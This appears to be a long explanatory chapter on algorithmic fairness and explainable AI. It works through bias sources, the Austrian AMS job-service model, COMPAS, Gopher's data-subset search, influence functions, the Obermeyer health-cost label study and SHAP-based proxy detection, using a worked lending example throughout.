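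- **Evaluation bias** arises when the test data don't resemble the people the model will serve. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so commercial systems could do badly on them and still get good marks.
- **Deployment bias** arises when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose. Some courts have used scores that predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences.

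They also write the process as a chain of functions. Let X and Y be the things one would like to know about people, such as their circumstances and whether they would repay a loan. A sampling function s picks the people to study. Two measurement functions, r and t, turn X and Y into the recorded versions X′ and Y′. Training then finds a function f, and someone combines its prediction with other information z to make a decision d:

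X′ = r(X), Y′ = t(Y), f: X′ → Y′, d = h(f(x′), z)

For the lender, Y is whether an applicant would repay and Y′ is whether a loan officer approved them. The bias lies in t, and collecting more data won't fix it because that changes only s. Representation bias lies in s, so a better sample helps, but a different training objective may not. Aggregation bias lies in f, which assumes that the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way for everyone, so hiding people's group from the model won't fix it.

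Suresh and Guttag give no table of remedies, because a table might suggest that a general set of solutions exists. Mehrabi and colleagues divide the sources of bias more finely, into 23 types grouped by whether they concern the data, the algorithm or the user.

### The Austrian job-service algorithm

*Bias does not equal bias* (Lopez, 2021) sorts biases by whether they are repairable in theory. In **technical bias**, the data misdescribe the world for reasons unrelated to structural inequality. In **socio-technical bias**, they misdescribe it because of structural inequality. In **societal bias**, they accurately describe an unequal society. Lopez counts an inequality as structural if it runs along a characteristic that anti-discrimination law protects. This criterion avoids the need to define fairness, but it excludes poverty, since the laws Lopez considers don't protect poor people as such.

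Her main case is a model that the Austrian public employment service, the AMS, announced in 2018. It used records from 2015 onwards to estimate a job seeker's chances of finding work, for instance at least three months' employment within the next seven months. It put people with high chances in group A, medium chances in group B and low chances in group C. The AMS planned to concentrate its support on group B and send group C to outside agencies. The published method deducted points for being a woman, being over 30 (and more for being over 50), having a disability, having childcare responsibilities or being a citizen of a country outside the EU. Someone with several of these disadvantages could therefore land in group C and lose the full support that someone with only one might receive in group B.

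Lopez finds all three types of bias in this system. Data from before the pandemic did not accurately describe the job market after it, which is technical bias. The records allowed only "male" and "female", although Austrian law recognises other genders, which is socio-technical bias. The deduction for women is societal bias, because women did find work less often than men with otherwise identical entries.

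The deduction was in the published formula, so nobody needed a post-hoc explanation to find it. The formula doesn't show why women did worse, however. Lopez attributes the difference to the combined prejudices of employers and institutions. That is plausible, but the coefficient would look the same if part of the difference came from something the AMS didn't record.

Lopez argues that deleting gender, age and the other characteristics would defeat the model's purpose, which is to tell apart people with different chances. She would keep the predictions but use them to give the most help to the people with the lowest chances. Austria's data protection authority banned the planned system in August 2020, and years of appeals followed. In September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the system does not breach data protection law, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies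 working conditions.

### Eight fairness goals

In *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness*, Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024) examine where in a system's life explanations could help. They divide that life into eight stages: problem formulation, data collection, data analysis, feature selection, model construction, model evaluation, deployment, and use. They attach eight fairness goals to these stages.

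| Fairness goal | Stage | What explanation could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness understanding (deciding what to aim for) | Problem formulation | Statistics on existing inequalities, and trials that show which fairness measures conflict |
| Data fairness | Data collection, data analysis, feature selection | Descriptions of who is in the data, and of the records or inputs that distort the model |
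| Formal fairness (meeting a mathematical measure) | Model construction, model evaluation | Comparisons of outputs between groups, and the inputs behind a gap |
| Perceived fairness | Model evaluation, deployment, use | Reasons that people can compare with their own ideas of fairness |
| Fairness with human oversight | Use | Similar past cases, or a statement of uncertainty, to help someone overrule a bad output |
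| Empowering fairness | Use | Counterfactual explanations, and advice on how to appeal and to whom |
| Long-term fairness | Use, and later versions | Fairness measures tracked over time |
| Informational fairness | All | A truthful account of the aims, data, trade-offs and limits |

Deck and colleagues count as explanation any information that helps someone understand some aspect of a system, including plain statistics and model cards. Under a definition this broad, explanation is almost certain to help with every goal. A stricter test is how many goals require information about the model's inner workings. Finding the inputs behind a gap and telling an applicant what would have changed a decision require it, but deciding what to aim for and tracking approval rates over time don't.

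They don't regard the eight goals as complete or fully separate. They deliberately left out procedural fairness because the term means different things in different disciplines. They also see a risk in giving applicants the advice that empowering fairness requires. Applicants who know exactly where the threshold lies can tailor their applications to it, and some will have better information than others.

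### COMPAS stage by stage

Deck and colleagues apply the mapping to COMPAS, the reoffending score, and ask what Northpointe could have done at each stage.

**Problem formulation.** Northpointe had tested its COMPAS score for predictive parity, and Deck and colleagues suggest that this may have been the wrong goal. They mistakenly describe predictive parity as "equality of error rates". Predictive parity requires high-risk labels to be correct equally often in each group, while equalized odds requires equal error rates. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity but not equalized odds.

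**Data collection and analysis.** Northpointe could have checked whether its data represented each group properly and looked for traces of discrimination, such as more arrests for minor offences in heavily policed black neighbourhoods. Arrest records alone can't reveal such discrimination, because they would look much the same if those neighbourhoods had more crime, so they would need to be compared with another measure of offending.

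**Feature selection.** A defendant's age and number of previous crimes predict reoffending best, but both correlate with race. Northpointe could have stated openly how it would handle these inputs, given the history behind the correlation.

**Model construction and evaluation.** Deck and colleagues think that also testing for equalized odds might have prevented substantial harm. It would have exposed the difference in error rates. But because the two groups' reoffending rates differ, Northpointe would then have had to choose which measure to give up. A focus group could have discussed that choice using the outcome statistics and some counterfactual explanations.

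**Deployment and use.** Northpointe could still teach judges what drives the score and how uncertain it is, and study how they use it. It could tell defendants which factors matter in general, so that they can lower their scores, and what produced their own score, so that they can contest it. The advice on lowering scores looks weak for COMPAS because defendants can't change their age or past convictions, though they could enter drug treatment, one of Deck and colleagues' examples. Northpointe could also track its fairness measures over time and publish a model card that discloses the trade-off between them.

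They acknowledge that all this assumes the company wants to be fair, which one can't take for granted with a proprietary product. The journalists who exposed the difference in error rates worked from scores and later arrests, without any explanation of the model.

### A matching table

The table below joins Suresh and Guttag's sources of harm to the stages used by Deck and colleagues. Several matches are inferred from how the methods work, and nobody has tested those methods side by side. Where the third column begins with "**None**", no explanation of the model would reveal the bias, and the column lists what to examine instead.

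| Stage | Bias | Explanation that could show it | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Badly chosen target, such as health costs in place of medical need | **None.** Compare the target with a direct measure of what matters | People with equal scores have unequal needs | Which target to use instead |
| Data collection | Too few examples of a group | **None.** Count people by group and compare with the population | Which groups are scarce | How much worse the model will do on them |
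| Data collection | Past decisions used as correct answers | Influence estimates | Which past decisions taught the model a pattern | Whether those decisions were wrong |
| Data analysis | Accurate record of an unequal society | Statistics by group, or a readable model's weights | How strongly group goes with the outcome | Why it does |
| Feature selection | Proxy for a protected attribute | Feature attribution, with data on who has the feature | Whether the model uses the proxy, and for whom that matters | Whether the use is justified |
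| Feature selection | Categories that leave people out, such as two genders | Counterfactual explanations | Which values the system allows | How it would treat the people it leaves out |
| Model construction | One model for groups that differ | Attributions from a separate model for each group | Inputs whose meaning differs between groups | Whether a difference in a small group is chance |
| Model construction | Training choices that sacrifice rare cases | Attributions before and after the change | Inputs that the new model has stopped using | Whether the saving was worth it |
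| Model evaluation | Unrepresentative test data | **None.** Read the documentation of the test set and the results by group | Groups that the test hardly covers | Performance on groups nobody recorded |
| Deployment and use | Scores used for another purpose, or trusted too much | **None.** Study the decisions people make with the scores | Where practice departs from the design | Whether a different design would have prevented it |

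The badly chosen target is the most instructive of the marked rows, because the system can do serious harm even when the model is accurate and its explanations are faithful. Lopez describes an American system that used predicted health costs to decide which patients needed extra care. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system gave Black patients lower scores than their illnesses warranted. A SHAP explanation would have correctly shown which inputs raised a patient's predicted costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. Once the system had a better target, far more Black patients received extra care.

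The rows on feature selection show why one method is rarely enough. Attribution could show that the Austrian model used gender, but not that it recognised only two genders. A few counterfactual explanations would reveal this restriction, because they can change a person's gender only to another value that the system accepts.

Even the right method leaves a gap in the last column, which somebody has to fill with information from outside the model. The lender's attributions show the postcode penalty. A smaller share of applicants from flagged areas would repay (6 of 8, against 10 of 12 from unflagged areas), but this difference doesn't justify the penalty when applicants with the same number of years in the job are compared. Everyone with three or more years would repay, wherever they live. The model's explanation doesn't include this fact, because the lender never trained the model on repayment.

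### Fixing the system or acting outside it

Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, use Lopez's types to decide what someone should do after an explanation has revealed a bias. They call their framework RR-XAI, after two routes to justice that the philosopher Nancy Fraser described. *Recognition* means acknowledging people's identities and ending the stereotypes that misrepresent them. *Redistribution* means changing who has money, property and other resources. The person who receives an explanation asks up to three questions:

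1. Does the explanation reveal that the system uses an identity category, such as gender, or a proxy for one?
2. If so, does this use deviate from reality?
3. If it deviates, is a structural inequality the direct cause?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the bias is socio-technical and calls for recognition. If the system uses the category in a way that matches an unjust reality, the bias is societal and calls for redistribution. The framework excludes technical bias because it doesn't stem from structural inequality.

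Fahimi and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with invented cases in which a company turns SHAP's three most important inputs into a short letter. In the hiring case, a tech company tells a rejected applicant that she has less than three years' experience in the sector, went to an all-female college and doesn't know Java. The college is an obvious proxy for gender. They suppose that the system learned from CVs that came mostly from men, and they call the bias socio-technical. The company can withdraw the system and balance the data, perhaps with synthetic CVs. The applicant can use the letter in court. EU law forbids sex discrimination in employment, and the letter may support a presumption of discrimination that the company would then have to rebut. In a real case, Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

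In the credit case, a bank tells an applicant that the main factors in its refusal were the age of her oldest account (ten years), her four credit cards and her lack of a real estate loan. The loan is also a proxy for gender, because women have historically owned less property, but the bank doesn't tell her this, so she would have to know it already. Fahimi and colleagues regard real estate loans as a lawful and accurate sign of financial reliability, so they call this bias societal.

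The responses differ because repairing the data would have different effects. If the hiring data misrepresent women, better data would improve the company's model and end that injustice. If the credit data are accurate, there is nothing to correct. The bank could make its model ignore property, but women would still own less of it, and the model might predict repayment less well. A lasting remedy would have to change who owns property. This doesn't excuse the bank, and Fahimi and colleagues say that finding a societal bias can be a reason not to use a system. The bank's legal position is also less secure than they suggest, since EU law restricts neutral-looking criteria that disadvantage one sex unless the user can justify them.

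How much an explanation helps in court depends on the law. *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (Lorch and Streitbörger, 2026) criticises a draft reform of Germany's equal treatment act for ignoring algorithmic discrimination. It mentions a delivery company that locked a Black rider out of his work account because its identity check didn't recognise his face.

### Is the hiring bias societal too?

The past CVs may accurately record a labour market in which tech companies mostly hired men. Fahimi and colleagues concede that one could therefore call the hiring bias societal, and that the choice of label depends on which version of reality one commits to. Lopez makes a similar point about the two-gender records in Austria, which one could also read as an accurate picture of a society that treats gender as binary.

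The two invented cases use different versions of reality. Fahimi and colleagues compare the hiring system with the legal requirement that gender make no difference, but they compare the credit system with actual property ownership. Swapping the standards would reverse the answers, because the hiring system would then match the labour market as it is, and the credit system would depart from a world in which women had the same chance to buy a house. A company would therefore have an incentive to choose the standard that attributes its problem to society.

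Suresh and Guttag's distinction between Y and Y′ makes the question easier to answer. The hiring data can be accurate about Y′, whom companies hired, and inaccurate about Y, who could do the job. If graduates of all-female colleges do the job at least as well as other people with the same experience and skills, the penalty is an error that the company should fix, even if the data record past hiring accurately. In the credit case, if people without real estate loans default more often than others in similar circumstances, the bank's data are right and the inequality comes from outside the data.

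However, women may have fewer years in the sector because companies kept turning them away. Experience would then predict ability but still carry an old injustice into the new decision. The same letter would contain a societal bias in its first item and a socio-technical one in its second. The test also needs outcomes for people the company never hired, which the company doesn't have.

The answer is clear for the lender because the postcode penalty doesn't help predict repayment. But if employers in the flagged areas often closed, so that people there really did default more at the same number of years, the bias would be societal. Dropping the penalty would then lead the lender to approve some people who couldn't repay, and better jobs in those areas would do more good. The formula could be identical in both cases, as could every attribution and counterfactual computed from it, so no explanation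 of the model can answer RR-XAI's second question.

Choosing a remedy inside the system needs the same care. Adding synthetic CVs will help if the original problem was a shortage of women, as with the heart attack records. But someone has to decide whether each invented applicant was a good candidate. If recruiters rejected women who could do the job, and the company copies that pattern onto the new CVs, the system will still penalise an all-female college even though the dataset is balanced.

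## Tracing unfairness to training data and labels

Attributions and counterfactuals describe a trained model. To find out why the model learned to penalise an input, a developer has to examine the training data, and can do much of this work before training a model.

### Checks before training

Deck and colleagues suggest starting with descriptive statistics. The lender could compare each group's share of past applicants with its share of the population the lender serves. It would then compare the groups' inputs. If past applicants resembled the current twenty, group A averaged five years in the job and group B four, and flagged postcodes were three times as common in group B.

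The lender should next check the labels, which are the loan officers' decisions. A lower approval rate for group B might only reflect shorter time in the job, so the lender should compare applicants with equal time in their jobs. If officers approved applicants from unflagged areas with three years in the job but rejected applicants from flagged areas with the same time, the postcode penalty is already visible in the data.

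*FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a code editor extension that lets developers check a dataset for unfairness before they choose a model. It trains a stand-in neural network on the data and uses it to search for discriminatory cases and differences between groups. Because the network learns from the dataset's labels, it can't show whether those labels record the wrong thing.

Statistics also don't explain what a column means. For example, researchers use the Adult dataset, a standard collection of 48,000 records, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and a count by sex shows that men do so more often. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, point out that the income column reports household income for married people, and that the data contain more married men than married women. Part of the apparent pay gap therefore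 comes from how the data record income.

Developers should be able to learn this from dataset documentation. Deck and colleagues mention datasheets, which are documents that accompany a dataset, and Anik and Bunt's "data-centric explanations", which describe how people collected the data and how its values are distributed. The lender's datasheet would need to state that the "approved" column records an officer's decision, and that nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

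### Finding the rows behind a gap

Pradhan and colleagues built a system called Gopher, which searches for the part of the training data most responsible for a model's bias. An attribution might tell a developer that an applicant's sex and marital status lowered a prediction. Gopher aims for a statement about the data, for instance that most of a loan model's gender bias comes from its records of unmarried women who own houses. It works in five steps:

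1. **Measure the bias.** The developer chooses a fairness measure F, such as the approval gap, and computes it on test data that the model didn't see in training.
2. **Describe subsets of the training rows by readable conditions**, such as "flagged postcode and three or four years in the job". The share of rows that meet the conditions is the subset's support.
3. **Estimate each subset's responsibility**, the proportion by which the bias would fall if the developer removed those rows and retrained the model:

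   R(S) = (F(θ) − F(θ without S)) / F(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the original model, and "θ without S" for those of a model trained on the remaining rows.
4. **Rank the subsets** by responsibility divided by support, and skip any that overlap too much with a higher-ranked one.
5. **Search for an edit.** For each top subset, Gopher searches for the single edit, applied to all its rows, that would reduce the bias most.

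Suppose the lender's file contains 1,000 past decisions, 400 of them on applicants from flagged areas. If the lender removed all 400, the model could not learn a postcode penalty, and the approval gap among the twenty current applicants would fall from 30 points to zero. The responsibility of those 400 decisions is therefore 1, and their ranking score is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

Now suppose that removing only the 50 flagged applicants with three or four years in the job would halve the penalty to five points and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. The group B applicant with four years would get a loan, and the gap would fall to 20 points. This subset's responsibility is only a third, but its score is 0.33/0.05 = 6.7. It ranks higher than the broader subset because it accounts for more bias per row.

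There are too many possible subsets to try them all. Gopher starts with single conditions and joins them in pairs, then in longer combinations. It drops any subset below a minimum size, 5% of the rows in the main experiments, and keeps a combination only if its responsibility exceeds that of each part. The last rule keeps descriptions short, but it can discard a better subset. In the lender's case, "flagged postcode" alone has a responsibility of 1, so the search would discard the narrower subset before ranking it.

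### Influence functions and their limits

Computing responsibility exactly means training a new model for every subset. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reviews, estimate the new model from the old one. If a model has n training rows, removing row z changes the bias by roughly

ΔF ≈ (1/n) ∇F(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

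The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z, θ) is the slope of the model's error on row z, which measures how strongly and in which direction the row pulls the parameters. H is the curvature of the average error over all rows, and H⁻¹ converts that pull into how far the parameters would move if the row were removed. ∇F(θ) converts that movement into a change in bias. A negative result means that the model would be fairer without the row (*Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, 2025). Adding up the results for a subset's rows gives an estimate of the effect of removing the whole subset.

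Adding up the influence of single rows becomes unreliable for large subsets. For example, a model might predict a single approval rate for flagged areas from 100 past decisions, of which 40 were approvals. If the lender removes five rejections, the true rate becomes 40/95, or 42.1%, and the influence estimate is 42%. If it removes 50 rejections, the true rate becomes 40/50, or 80%, but the estimate is only 60%. The sum ignores that each removal gives the remaining rows more weight.

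Pradhan and colleagues therefore prefer a second-order version, which accounts for the subset's size and the interactions between its rows. In this example it gives exactly 80%.

The derivation assumes that the model's error is a smooth function with a single lowest point, which is true of logistic regression but not of neural networks. On a small network, Pradhan and colleagues found that even second-order estimates fell far short of the true effect.

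The bias measure has to be smooth as well, and the approval gap isn't. The lender could cut the postcode penalty from ten points to seven without changing any of the twenty decisions, so the slope of the gap would be zero even though the penalty causes all of it. A measure such as the difference between the groups' average scores would avoid this.

### What Gopher found and what it cost

Pradhan and colleagues tested Gopher on three datasets, using demographic parity as the main measure. The table shows the top-ranked subset for each dataset. They checked the results by removing each subset and retraining the model, so the reductions in bias are measured rather than estimated from influence.

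| Data | Records | Model | Share of rows removed | Fall in bias | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit risks | 1,000 | Logistic regression | 5.0% | 55.2% | 18 seconds |
| Adult incomes | 48,000 | Small neural network | 7.9% | 12.0% | 56 seconds |
| New York police stops | 72,548 | Logistic regression | 16.9% | 25.6% | 91 seconds |

The German subset consists of women aged 45 or over. Older people in these data mostly have good credit ratings, so removing some of them weakened the link between age and credit. Recording the same women as men under 45 would have cut the bias by 42.0%. This edit identifies the columns that matter, though falsifying people's ages is not an acceptable way to repair a dataset.

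On the Adult data, removing all married people, about 47% of the rows, would have nearly eliminated the bias. This condition also points most directly to the household income problem, but it didn't appear among the top results because the ranking divides responsibility by the size of the group. A developer looking for a flaw in data collection should therefore check responsibility on its own as well as the ranking.

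The search times exclude preparation, which took about 30 minutes for the neural network. Gopher was still much faster than retraining. Retraining that network without one subset took more than ten seconds, so testing 3,000 subsets would take over eight hours. Allowing longer descriptions slows the search considerably. On the German data, raising the limit from four conditions to six increased the search time from 17.5 seconds to about 25 minutes.

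Pradhan and colleagues also planted harmful records in training data, designed to resemble the genuine ones. A standard outlier detector found none of them. When the researchers grouped the rows into clusters and ranked the clusters by influence, the top two contained almost 70% of the planted records. This is encouraging for finding errors, but a subset's responsibility for bias doesn't prove that its rows are wrong, because removing accurate records of an unequal society can also reduce measured bias.

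### Newer methods

Influence functions need gradients, which random forests do not have. In *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) and *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (2025), Surve and Pradhan instead used machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the effects of training rows from a model without retraining it from scratch.

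*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how removing each training row would change the model's error on each of two groups. This requires only one large computation per group, after which estimating the effect of any row takes little compute. It then gives less weight to rows whose removal would help the disadvantaged group more than the other. Across seven datasets and four fairness measures, the version with a separate weight for each row cut the disparity by more than half in 19 of 28 cases.

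But their estimates compare predictions with the recorded labels. For the lender, a low error on group B would mean that the model accurately reproduced the officers' rejections, so a method that improves this accuracy could entrench the penalty.

Because some training labels may be wrong, *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) tests whether changing a few of them would change one person's prediction. The method ranks the training rows in two ways, by how much each label would matter in a linear model and by how similarly the network responds to that row and to the person. It then flips the labels at the top of the combined ranking, retrains the network, and checks whether the prediction changes.

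On three datasets small enough to test every single-label flip, one flip would change the prediction for 65 people, and the method found 61 of them. On four larger datasets, it changed between 9% and 22% of predictions by flipping at most 0.1% of the labels, while flipping labels at random changed between 2.5% and 7.5%. Standard influence functions were too slow to compare, taking between just under an hour and 70 hours for a single person on one of the smaller datasets.

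For the rejected applicant with 56 points, a result like this would show that the refusal depended on a few old decisions by loan officers, but not that those decisions were wrong. Kim and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to decide which labels to suspect, and how many.

Chance can also change a prediction, because the starting values and the order of the rows are random, so training twice on the same data can produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose estimating how a row changes the distribution of models that training might produce. They also show that influence functions can be derived this way without assuming that the training loss has a single lowest point, which gives some justification for using them on neural networks. Anyone who traces a decision to particular rows should at least retrain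 several times on unchanged data to see how often the decision changes anyway.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

Searching for the responsible rows doesn't help if every row is accurate but the label is a bad choice. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the commercial algorithm described in the previous section. It scored patients for extra care by predicting their costs in the following year.

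Obermeyer and colleagues first compared predictions with illness in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

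They then compared predictions with actual costs and found little difference by race. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, poor access to care and mistrust of doctors. They simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of qualifying patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

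An auditor who looked only at selection rates might have thought that the algorithm favoured Black patients, because they made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified. Feature attributions would have looked reasonable too. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't compute any, but the algorithm used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, and it didn't use race. SHAP would presumably have shown that serious diagnoses and high past spending raised a patient's score, as a doctor would expect. A sick patient who had received little care would have had a low score, correctly explained by their few insurance claims. An attribution divides up the predicted cost, so it can't show that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

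To test the choice of label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
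| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share and captured more illness but less of the spending. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process.

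*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this problem label bias, in which developers train a model on a biased stand-in for what they want to predict. It tells developers to ask whether the target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. Ordinary checks may miss a poor stand-in. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test, since it is a reliable and well-measured record of the care people use. The test that worked also required a measure of illness, which the algorithm's developers hadn't used as the label.

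### The lender's label

The lender has the same problem, because its label records officers' approvals instead of repayment. The attribution for the applicant with 56 points shows that the postcode counts, but not that the model learned this from the officers. A method like Gopher could trace the penalty to the officers' past decisions on applicants from flagged areas.

The label can also hide the bias from a fairness test. Suppose the officers would have decided all twenty current cases the same way the model did. If the lender treats their decisions as the true outcome, the model appears to approve every deserving applicant in both groups, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. Measured against repayment, the gap is 37.5 points. The approval gap is 30 points either way because it doesn't depend on the label, but the lender could blame that gap on group B's applications.

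To find out whether the officers were right, the lender needs repayment records, which it has only for applicants they approved. It could compare approved applicants from flagged and unflagged areas who had been in their jobs equally long. But if officers rejected nearly everyone from flagged areas with three or four years in the job, the comparison would include few people from the group that matters most, and those few may have been unusual in ways that persuaded an officer to make an exception. The lender might have to approve more applicants from that group and see whether they repay.

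## Finding which features produce a gap between groups

A developer can trace the postcode penalty back to the loan officers only if they already suspect the postcode. That isn't hard with two inputs, but a model with hundreds may contain several proxies nobody has thought of, so the developer needs a way to search the trained model for them.

The simplest method is to check whether the model relies on a protected attribute. A more useful one is to calculate how much each input contributes to the gap between groups. The most ambitious is to try to establish how group membership leads to the gap, which requires assumptions about the world outside the model.

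### Testing reliance on a protected attribute

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020) restates three fairness measures in terms of the protected attribute's SHAP values. Under its definitions, a model meets demographic parity if those values are close to zero. It meets equal opportunity if the values have similar distributions in each group among people whose true outcome was favourable. Equalized odds also requires similar distributions among people whose true outcome was unfavourable.

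They tested the idea on COMPAS. They had no access to the model, so they trained a set of decision trees to predict who received a low-risk score, and computed SHAP values for those trees. As a baseline, they shuffled the race column to remove its information. Race had an average absolute SHAP value of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for shuffled race. Being white raised the predicted chance of a low-risk score, and being African American lowered it. The distance between the two groups' distributions was about ten times as large for real race as for shuffled race.

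This only modestly supports the hypothesis. It covers one dataset, which researchers already knew to contain a racial gap. The substitute model received race as an input, so the result shows that race helps predict a COMPAS score, but not that COMPAS uses race. Jain and colleagues also didn't test the converse, whether a model is fair when its explanations show no reliance on race.

### Why a zero attribution proves little

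The lender's model disproves the converse, because the postcode stands in for group. Group's attribution is zero, yet the approval gap is 30 points.

A model can stop using a protected attribute and still produce almost the same gap between groups. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict high incomes on the Adult data, then retrained it with a penalty for relying on sex, using a technique from Dimanov and colleagues. The retrained model's output no longer depended on sex, but its predictions matched the original's for more than 98% of the test records, and the demographic parity gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. It relied instead on marital status and "relationship", a feature whose values include "husband" and "wife".

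Deleting the attribute altogether can work better, but how much better depends on the data. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on the Adult data and on 2023 census data from California and Louisiana, then retrained them without sex and, separately, without race. The table gives the gap between groups, in percentage points, in the share of people predicted to have high incomes.

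| Data | Men − women, sex included | Men − women, sex removed | White − Black, race included | White − Black, race removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| California | 10.8 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Louisiana | 25.6 | 12.9 | 26.1 | 15.5 |

Removing sex as a feature halved the gap in the Louisiana data but barely changed it in the Adult data, where marital status and relationship are strong proxies for sex. SHAP showed that both proxies gained influence after the removal. Grabowicz and colleagues designed a correction method to stop proxies from gaining influence this way.

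A gap can also arise without any proxy. Suppose the lender drops the postcode penalty, and three of the people in group B who would have repaid have one year in the job instead of three or more. The model would approve eight people in group A and five in group B, again a gap of 30 points, but group and postcode would both have attributions of zero. This time the gap would match a real difference in who would repay, and whether it was unfair would depend on the reasons for that difference.

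A large attribution to a protected attribute doesn't prove there is a gap either. Begley and colleagues corrected their income model so that it came close to demographic parity. In the corrected model, the influence of sex and relationship almost exactly offset that of marital status and the other inputs. A test of reliance on sex would have flagged this model, even though it had almost no gap.

### Two ways of filling in a missing feature

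Two ways of calculating Shapley values gave different answers earlier for the applicant with four years in the job and a flagged postcode. The **interventional** method ignores the known features when it fills in those not yet revealed. The **conditional** method fills them in with values typical of people who share the known features.

The most important difference for fairness is that the conditional method can give credit to features the model doesn't use, while the interventional method always gives them zero. The table shows the result of adding group to the list of features to explain, using the twenty applicants as the whole population.

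| Feature | Interventional | Conditional, without group | Conditional, with group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | −2 | −3.75 | −3.25 |
| Postcode | −6 | −4.25 | −3.5 |
| Group | 0 | not listed | −1.25 |
| Total | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The group feature receives −1.25 because, if we know nothing else about an applicant, learning that they belong to group B lowers their expected score from 64 to 60. The model hasn't changed, and group still has no effect on any score.

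Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same pattern in health data. They trained a linear model to predict which of 25,535 people would die within five years, without using body mass index as an input. The conditional method still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with waist size and other features the model did use. They suggest this could help detect a model that depends on a sensitive feature through its proxies, though they note that one could also look at correlations.

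But the conditional method can raise false alarms. Without the postcode penalty, the lender would approve eight people in each group. If the listed features were years in the job and group, every member of group B would still get a conditional attribution of −1 for group, because group B has on average one year less in the job.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that conditional attributions also depend on which features the analyst lists. If a sensitive feature always matches a harmless-looking one, listing both gives different attributions from listing only one, even though the model behaves identically. In the table above, adding group to the list changes the postcode's contribution from −4.25 to −3.5.

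They think the interventional method has problems too. It runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, such as a person whose recorded income doesn't match the sum of their recorded earnings. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its answers may be arbitrary, and Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this to hide discrimination.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional method for almost every purpose, because they think the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional method for risk management, because the interventional one can use impossible combinations of feature values.

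Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and conditional attribution depends on the question, and they ran two experiments, each favoring a different method. In the first, they took a model that predicted defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and changed each applicant's most important features to average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they chose the features by interventional attribution. In the second, they simulated patients' responses to a drug so that only 40 of 1,000 genes mattered. Conditional attribution found more of the 40, because it spreads credit among genes that vary together.

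By this reasoning, an auditor who asks whether the model uses group membership, or how its use of postcode affects people, should choose the interventional method. An auditor looking for proxies could choose the conditional one and treat the results as leads to investigate. Either way, it's worth checking what the software computes. Kumar and colleagues note that KernelSHAP, a standard SHAP algorithm, is meant to estimate conditional values but approximates them by assuming that features are independent, so in practice it gives interventional values.

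### Dividing the gap among the inputs

Begley and colleagues wanted attributions that explain the gap itself. They kept the Shapley formula and replaced the model's output with a quantity whose average is the gap. Let a = 0 for people in group A and a = 1 for people in group B, and let p(a) be each group's share of the applicants. For a person with inputs x, define

g(x, a) = f(x) × (−1)ᵃ / p(a)

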